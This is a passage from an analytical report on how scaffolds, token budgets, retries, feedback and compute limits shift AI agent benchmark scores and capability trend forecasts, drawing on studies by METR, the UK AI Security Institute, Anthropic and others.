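Newer models can show similar gaps. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tests whether agents can build a software repository from scratch. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 17 tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Scores also fell when the scaffold changed for Claude Opus 5.5 (from 14 to 11), GPT-6 Sol (from 9 to 6) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (from 10 to 9). The scores come from one run per task. Astra solved four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

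### Experiments that found small differences

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of the same kind as Terminal-Bench. They ran two models once per task in each of three open-source scaffolds, for 300 runs in total:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 |
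| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 |

With the same model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points across the three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly different totals, which would make the largest gap 10 points. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, so the products as shipped might differ more. Token counts differ about 40-fold between Goose and OpenCode.

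METR measures time horizons mostly with its own general scaffolds, and critics suspected that Claude Code and Codex, which their makers have tuned for their own models, would give longer horizons. To test this, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct. It also measured GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its results and recalculating the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these bootstrap samples, very close to the 50% expected from a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

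METR checked whether its set-up had put the commercial products at a disadvantage. Opus in Claude Code was still gaining when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. METR also rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. The products were still at a disadvantage because Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though there was no user. Earlier METR tests, including ones with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had not found major improvements either.

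In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most of these experiments lack. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Switching the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best across the seven models.

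Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 easier tasks. Liu and Han compared the three scaffolds in pairs for each model. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% interval excluded any difference larger than 5 points. But Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hardest tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, though the difference was under 2 points on the larger set.

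Liu and Han's cost figures cast doubt on the 40-fold token gap. They calculated the cost of each run from its token counts, and the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest for one model but less than 10% more for others. They also found that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step. The totals that Vats and Golev report for Goose average only about 750 tokens per turn, including the task and the history. Goose probably counts tokens differently, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible contributor to the gap.

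### What a non-significant difference means

A non-significant difference means that luck could plausibly have produced the observed gap, not that the two scaffolds are equally good. The interval from 0 to 18 points on Terminal-Bench Pro is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 18 points. Starting from MiniMax's 46%, 18 points would be about 0.8 logits, as large as the offset that brought a forecast forward by half a year in the worked example.

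To show that an effect is small, an experiment has to exclude large ones, and this takes many tasks. Based on how often reruns disagree, Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Near a score of 80%, 5 points is 0.35 logits, or almost three months of progress at the SWE-bench Verified trend of 1.5 logits a year. Their larger comparison is therefore precise enough for forecasts measured in years, but not for determining whether one model is two months ahead of another.

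METR's percentages likewise show which scaffold is ahead, but not by how much. A share of 50.7% makes a large advantage for Claude Code unlikely, but METR's error bars are so wide that the test could easily miss a 1.25-fold difference in the horizon. That difference equals about two months of progress at the long-run doubling time.

A significant result from a single run can also mislead. In the first of two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored significantly lower than OpenCode, by 3.4 points. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant.

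### Why the results disagree

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. The gaps on tau-bench and Zero2Repo amount to only three or four tasks and could disappear if the experiments were repeated. But chance can't explain the gaps of 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, or the repeated advantage of structured scaffolds for Claude models on GAIA.

Model strength does not explain why some tests found a difference between scaffolds and others did not. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no difference in METR's test, while its successor, Opus 4.7, showed one of the largest differences on GAIA. Among the models that Liu and Han ran on the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B had the widest gap between scaffolds, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest scores.

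A better explanation is how much the scaffolds differ in what they let the model do. Claude Code, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and METR's scaffolds are all general programs that let a model run commands, read the output and continue, so a capable model can often work around a missing feature. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. The GAIA scaffolds, by contrast, differed in how they gave the model access to the web, which most GAIA questions require.

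*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows that the effect of changing how a scaffold manages a model's memory can depend on the size of that memory. It compared two methods within the same scaffold. One kept the whole conversation, and the other shortened old tool results as the memory filled and intervened when work stalled. When the model could hold only 20,480 tokens at a time, the second method raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger memory, the two methods had similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

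Specialization can add a further gain, as the 11-to-1 result on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard suggests. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench, where agents recreate a whole program. Helper agents with benchmark-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helper agents with general software jobs, such as design or testing, lowered both models' scores. The studies that found little effect mostly compared one general scaffold with another, so they would not have detected this kind of gain.

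Specialization is hard to distinguish from tuning on the benchmark. A scaffold's builders usually improve it by watching it fail on particular tasks, and some of what they learn will apply only to those tasks. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compared five scaffolds on 18 tasks with four small models. Wang and Huang's own scaffold, Mingbird, had the highest average with every model, by 0.075 to 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they also wrote the test suite. Some of the lead probably comes from specialization, because Mingbird targets small models and its rivals mostly target large ones, but measuring how much would require an outside test. The leaked examples in tau-bench's few-shot scaffold are an extreme case of the same problem.

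A scaffold can help one model and hurt another, depending on how well its tools fit each model. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original code of several benchmarks with a shared scaffold. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a database benchmark, largely because structured tool calls replaced a text format that the original software often failed to parse. On the retail part of tau-bench, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. Both models are old. The original scores came from other people's runs, so the scaffold may not be the only difference.

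A model maker's own scaffold is not necessarily the best fit for its model. METR found no advantage for the makers' products. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's own scaffold solved 21 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, while the other three scaffolds solved 19 to 23. But training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), whom Liu and Han cite, found that models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points in another. As companies train models more inside their own products, scores from a neutral scaffold will match users' results less closely.

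Broken integrations can produce the largest gaps. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2026) in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A technical detail also seems to explain the 8-to-9-point deficit of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although this gain was not quite statistically significant.

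*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes an earlier example. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools at all because their developers had optimized them for other scaffolds. Faults like these are unlikely to affect a forecast's older and newer data points equally. Epoch AI later found that companies hosting open models served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and that such hosting bugs tend to get fixed after release. An early test can therefore understate a new model's ability because of hosting bugs as well as the lack of a suitable scaffold.

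The choice of scaffold seems to matter little when the scaffolds are complete, general and properly connected, and the model has enough memory and suitable tools. It matters a lot when one of these conditions fails or when a scaffold contains task-specific help. A forecaster who knows only the names of two scaffolds usually can't tell which case applies.

### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

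Several experiments suggest that scaffolds help weaker models more than stronger ones. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compared models working in scaffolds with the same models answering directly, on tasks that require reasoning over very long texts. The best scaffold added 38.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which had started at zero, but only 8 points for GPT-5.6-sol, which had started at 60%. *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialist scaffold for simulating materials. On the hardest type of task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been making a systematic sign error, and the scaffold raised its score from 0.18 to 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 did not make that error, and its score went from 0.62 to 0.59, a change within the noise.

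Hu and colleagues compared results for successive Claude models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The last column is the gain from the older model to the newer one on the logit scale:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 0.50 |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 69.0% | 0.29 |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% | 0.19 |

The advantage of OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points to 5.5, so the same two models appear more than twice as far apart in the simplest scaffold as in OpenHands. These are leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, so other settings may have differed.

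Hu and colleagues then ran ten models themselves, in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. If switching scaffolds changed the result on about 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's hardest set, the change in the lead would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the narrowing could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode raised the weakest model's score only slightly and the middle models' scores more, while the strongest model scored almost the same in both scaffolds.

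The same study found the reverse on more open-ended work. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode, which led by 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Level 2 results on GAIA also count against a general decline, as do the three-task gaps for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on Zero2Repo, though those gaps are weak evidence.

A model can look insensitive to scaffolds on one benchmark and sensitive on another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules on 156 cases for each pair of model and scaffold. The scaffold had a significant effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no detectable effect on its successor, V4.1-Flash. But in Liu and Han's study, V4.1-Flash solved 14 percentage points more of the hardest tasks in one scaffold than in another. The banking study's evidence that scaffold effects differ among models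 is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

Some of the apparent shrinking is a product of the percentage scale, which compresses offsets near the top. Liu and Han's pass rates on the larger task set show how much this matters:

| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 4.9 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 9.2 | 0.49 |
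| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6% | 81.8% | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 2.0 | 0.36 |

The gap for Claude Opus 5.5 is less than half the gap for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in points but larger in logits, although the Opus difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is better evidence that the gap shrinks, because OpenHands' advantage there also fell in logits, from 0.57 to 0.25.

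Wang and Huang describe other ways a test can create a trend in scaffold effects. If small models score zero in one scaffold whatever their size, the gap to a better scaffold will grow as the models improve. If models reach the maximum score in both scaffolds, the gap will shrink. A model from a different family in the middle of the size range can produce a peak in the gap. Their own results contained all three patterns, and they concluded that four model sizes could not settle the question.

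The evidence suggests that scaffold effects rise and then fall as models improve, rather than declining steadily. A model that is too weak can't use an elaborate scaffold, a somewhat stronger one gains from it, and a model that has nearly mastered the tasks no longer needs it. If this pattern holds, scaffold effects will shrink as scores approach a benchmark's maximum and may return when its makers release a harder version.

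Unlike a constant offset, a shrinking one changes the slope of a trend line even when every score comes from the same scaffold. In the worked example, the backbones improved by 1.5 logits a year and a tuned scaffold added 0.8. If that advantage shrank steadily to zero over the two years, a line through the tuned scores would rise by only 1.1 logits a year. It would reach 97% after 3.3 years, about four months later than the plain scaffold would. That would be too late as a forecast for the best available system, since anyone could switch to the plain scaffold once the tuned one had lost its advantage.

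When a series moves from plain to tuned scaffolds, a tuned-scaffold advantage that shrinks as models improve reduces the error instead. If the tuned scaffold added only 0.4 logits to the two newest models in the example, the bias in the slope would be 0.24 logits a year rather than 0.48. An advantage that grows as models improve, as on ProgramBench, would increase the bias.

Improvements to the scaffolds themselves can also change the offset, but the evidence for this is weaker than their frequent updates suggest. Liu and Han report that Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled. Liu and Han themselves found that Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result with a year-old release of Claude Code, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate change.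 Larger redesigns may matter more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so Epoch AI's scores from before and after that month come from different scaffolds.

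## Experiments that change only the budget

An agent's score also depends on its interaction budget, which determines when it has to stop. Researchers can measure this effect by changing only the budget and keeping the backbone, scaffold and tasks the same. A much larger budget adds more than ten points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others.

### Limits in different units

Limits on tokens, steps, clock time, money, attempts and computer memory can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because agents differ in how fast they work, how much they write at each step and how much their tokens cost.

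Two token budgets of the same size can allow very different amounts of work, because evaluators may count tokens differently. The scaffold usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so input tokens far outnumber output tokens. Much of this input is cached, meaning the provider has stored it from the previous step. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached input towards its budget of 100 million tokens per task, but another evaluator might leave it out or count only the model's output.

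Converting steps into tokens requires data from actual runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this for SWE-bench Pro, where published evaluations stop agents after 50 to 250 steps. They recorded how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached those step counts, which was 473,000 at 50 steps and 16 million at 250. Five times as many steps therefore used 34 times as many tokens, probably because each later step sends a longer conversation. Wordier models would have used more tokens for the same number of steps.

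A time limit favours agents that work on several solutions at once, while a token limit favours agents that refine a single solution. On competitive programming problems, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that working in parallel took less time than refining one solution but used tokens less efficiently. Under the same eight-hour limit on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens over its whole leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, according to the Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement. A token cap well above Opus's usage could have stopped many of Sonnet's runs.

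Changing the limit can also change what a model appears to be good at. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for training another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because the longer limit gave it time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty. It also did best on a different group of tasks under each limit. The two set-ups had other, smaller differences, so the extra time may not explain the whole rise.

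### One try or several

When an agent attempts each task several times, evaluators can report either the average success rate, which estimates how often a single try succeeds, or pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

Averaging over several runs is worthwhile because a single run is noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was picked. They recommend treating pass@k as an optimistic bound and the chance that all k attempts succeed as a pessimistic one.

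Pass@k describes what a user would get only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this automatically, but a patient with ten different medical answers has no automatic way to tell which one is correct.

### The AISI experiment

The broadest controlled test of budgets is the study by McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models worked in the same ReAct scaffold on the same tasks from five benchmarks:

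- 86 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0
- 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro
- 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics
- 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many academic fields
- 100 conversations from the hard part of HealthBench, where a language model grades medical advice against doctors' checklists.

Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced its older part so the model could keep working. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer.

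Every model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In the first, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the second, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

Ordinary tests don't tell an agent whether its answer is correct, so it has to judge for itself when to stop. An agent given that help can discard a wrong answer and try something else. The condition without feedback was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

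The table shows how many points the larger budgets added, averaged over the six models. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
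| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the two conditions combined, the average on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 30% to 42%. That is a gain of 0.5 logits, or about four months of progress at the worked example's rate of 1.5 logits a year. The gains differed widely among models, and the FrontierMath figure is especially rough because each of the twelve problems is worth 8.3 points.

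The gain on Terminal-Bench is small partly because it is measured from a starting budget of 7.3 million tokens. That budget corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. Most of that improvement came within the range of budgets that published evaluations use. Two published scores from opposite ends of that range can therefore differ considerably, even though raising the budget beyond it adds little.

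### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treated a model's score curve as flat if its slope at the largest budget was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six curves flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

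The rule counts even a small gain as "still improving". A slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget means a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling, which is one or two of the 430 runs that each model made on Terminal-Bench in each condition. The result for any one model is weak evidence, but the same result across all six is more convincing.

McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests in which agents always received feedback. In the first, a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. The scores of two of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had already completed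 most of the steps.

On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within 16,000 tokens. One likely reason is that the agents had no tools to check their advice with. The lack of tools can't be the full explanation, because the agents had none on Humanity's Last Exam either, where their scores did improve. But an exam question has one short correct answer, and each new submission gave the agents another chance to get it right. McFadyen and colleagues add that the HealthBench grader may not give better answers higher scores, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

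Older models were more often unable to make use of a larger budget. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, most models' performance levelled off far below their token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise finds that scores level off in every period, but that the largest useful budget grows over time.

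If so, a fixed budget cap will lower newer models' scores more than older models' scores. In the measurement model, the offset becomes more negative over time, which makes the fitted trend too shallow. AISI did find a steeper trend in its cybersecurity results with a larger budget.

An agent that fails after hitting a limit might have failed without the limit too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. A substantially larger budget barely improved its success rate.

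### More submissions and parallel runs

The number of submissions sometimes mattered more than the number of tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling the token limit added 0.3 points, but letting agents submit more than once added 14.4 points, raising the score from about 53% to 67%. That is 0.6 logits, or almost five months of progress at 1.5 logits a year. Agents without feedback still gained 12.7 points, and they tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. The gain probably came largely from prompting agents to reconsider their approach after each submission. A scaffold could include the same prompt in an ordinary test.

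Feedback had its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. About a third of runs without feedback contained at least one correct answer, compared with about half of runs with feedback. The same models on the same questions could thus have a published score of about 24%, 33% or 50%.

McFadyen and colleagues also estimated how scores would change if agents divided a fixed number of tokens among ten separate runs, with a task counting as solved if any run succeeded. At the largest budgets, dividing the tokens raised the estimated score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench, and by 2.8 points each on SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. At smaller budgets, it lowered scores on the three benchmarks that require tools, because no single run got far enough. On Terminal-Bench, ten runs beat one only when the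 total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from dividing the tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath.

HealthBench scores rose the most with parallel runs, from 50% to 78%, but this figure is doubtful. The benchmark's grader often gave noticeably different scores from two stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often. The errors do cancel in an average, but not when only the best of ten scores counts, because an answer graded too high is then more likely to be chosen.

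### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs on the same task need broadly similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success on a single task climbs steeply within a fairly narrow range of budgets. This range falls at different budgets for different tasks, so the average score over a whole benchmark rises smoothly, by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget.

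This also explains why one long run is not equivalent to several shorter ones. If a task takes about 10 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens each will almost always fail.

The tasks that need the most tokens are usually the ones that take people longest. AISI compared the two for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, using the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each task. The relation follows a power law:

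tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

The constant c sets the overall level, and the fitted exponent α was roughly between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if α is 1, and five times as many if α is 0.7.

Solving the formula for human time gives the longest task that fits within a budget B:

longest task = (B/c)^(1/α)

A token cap makes tasks above a certain length fail however capable the agent is, while short tasks still get a full attempt. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If that one task were typical, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would rule out tasks longer than about 1 hour 40 minutes if the tokens needed grow in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), or about 35 minutes if they grow as task length to the power 0.7. Raising the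 cap tenfold would make the longest possible task 10 to 27 times longer, depending on the exponent. An agent's time horizon would usually grow by less, because agents also fail long tasks for other reasons.

A budget cap that cuts off long tasks narrows the measured gap between a strong model and a weak one, even though both have the same budget. The strong model loses tasks that it could have solved, while the weak model loses little because it would have failed those tasks anyway.

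The power law is only approximate. Individual tasks vary a lot around the line, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity. The data also leave out any task that no agent solved within its limit, which may make the exponent look smaller than it is. AISI's rule of thumb, which gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, rises much faster than the fitted law. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the rule of thumb implies a thousand times as many, so it is a poor basis for setting a budget.

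Evaluators may not always need the full budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation had used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But short runs can't reliably show which hard tasks a new model will solve for the first time.

### Memory and processor limits

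The computer an agent runs on also limits what it can do. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

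Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one scaffold at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

Up to the threefold level, the agent's success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources had begun to make the tasks easier. One task, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large collection of data-science software, which works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during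 the installation. Other AI models code the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

Scores differed by 6 points in total between strict enforcement and no limit (p < 0.01). Around a success rate of 60%, that is 0.25 logits, or two months of progress at 1.5 logits a year. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

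Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the resources are known to match. An error of that size matters little for a trend over several years unless evaluators allow steadily more resources. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adopted Anthropic's method. Its team first ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

### Reducing a capability curve to one number

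A capability curve plots an agent's score against its budget. Leaderboards and trend lines use a single number from each curve, and the choice of number can change which agent ranks higher.

One hypothetical agent, A, solves 40% of tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points each time the budget grows tenfold. Another, B, solves 30% with the same starting budget but gains 20 points each time.

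| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 million tokens | 40% | 30% |
| Score at 10 million tokens | 45% | 50% |
| Score at 100 million tokens | 50% | 70% |
| Tokens needed to score 40% | 1 million | 3.2 million |
| Tokens needed to score 50% | 100 million | 10 million |

In a July 2026 note, METR describes the main ways to measure ability. Most evaluations report the score at a fixed level of spending. This works well if both models' scores have stopped rising by that level, but otherwise the ranking may depend on which level the evaluator chose. A low cap can still be useful on an easy benchmark. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens on some cybersecurity tasks because without it the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

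An evaluator can instead raise the budget until the score stops improving and report the score at that plateau. This comes closest to measuring what an agent can do when budget is no concern. But neither A nor B reaches a plateau in the table, and a curve can also flatten because of a time limit or poor memory management rather than the model. Plateau scores also don't show how many tokens each agent used, and one agent may need a hundred times as many as another to reach the same score.

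The third option is the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which suits questions about how quickly a given ability is becoming cheaper. A forecaster who followed only this measure would miss much of the progress in newer models, because McFadyen and colleagues found that these models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, rather than by doing the same work with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they detected no significant reduction in token use. The measure is also undefined for a model that never reaches the chosen score, and the choice of score can change which model looks cheaper, as A is cheaper at 40% and B at 50%.

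Irregular proposes a related figure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money goes mostly into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That is sensible for someone who wants to buy solutions cheaply, but that budget may be too small for the agent to solve the hardest tasks, so results at that point can understate what the agent can do.

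Sometimes the choice of budget makes no difference. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the physical layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with about three times as many (34.5 million).

Curves also depend on how evaluators obtain them. McFadyen and colleagues made long runs and recorded when each first reached a correct answer, which gives the score for every smaller budget without further runs. But METR points out that an agent may plan differently if it knows it has a day rather than a week. An agent that knew its budget was small might choose a quicker approach, so curves read from long runs may understate scores at small budgets and overstate the gain from larger ones.

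### Can a large enough budget buy any score?

With an unlimited budget, an agent could in principle pass many tests by guessing until something works. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues raised this objection in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), which METR quotes. Their example was AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

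The objection is a good reason to reject scores reported without a budget. It is weaker when applied to a curve of score against budget, because the curve shows how much budget each extra point took. For example, it would show that a system needed a million tries to reach 30%, which is a poor result.

Unlimited retries also require a reliable way to recognize success. Brown and colleagues (2024), cited by METR, found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. When no automatic check was available and the system chose an answer by majority vote or with a model that rates answers, the improvement levelled off after several hundred attempts. A larger budget can therefore raise scores much more in programming, where automated tests can check answers, than in medicine.

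The cost of human labour is a natural point at which to stop raising an agent's budget. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff member joelbkr, calls a budget adequate if the agent can spend until its performance levels off or, for those who care about cost, until it has spent more than a person would need for the same task. Many benchmarks set far lower limits. The tasks in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Even AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

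Comparing costs also helps to separate two reasons for rising token use. An agent may use more tokens because the task is larger, or because spending more improves its score. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the first should not be mistaken for the second. A person would also need more time for a larger task, so the agent's cost as a share of the human cost stays about the same. Forecasters should be more cautious when that share rises, because the agent is then approaching the point where hiring a person would be cheaper, and further gains from extra spending will soon run out.

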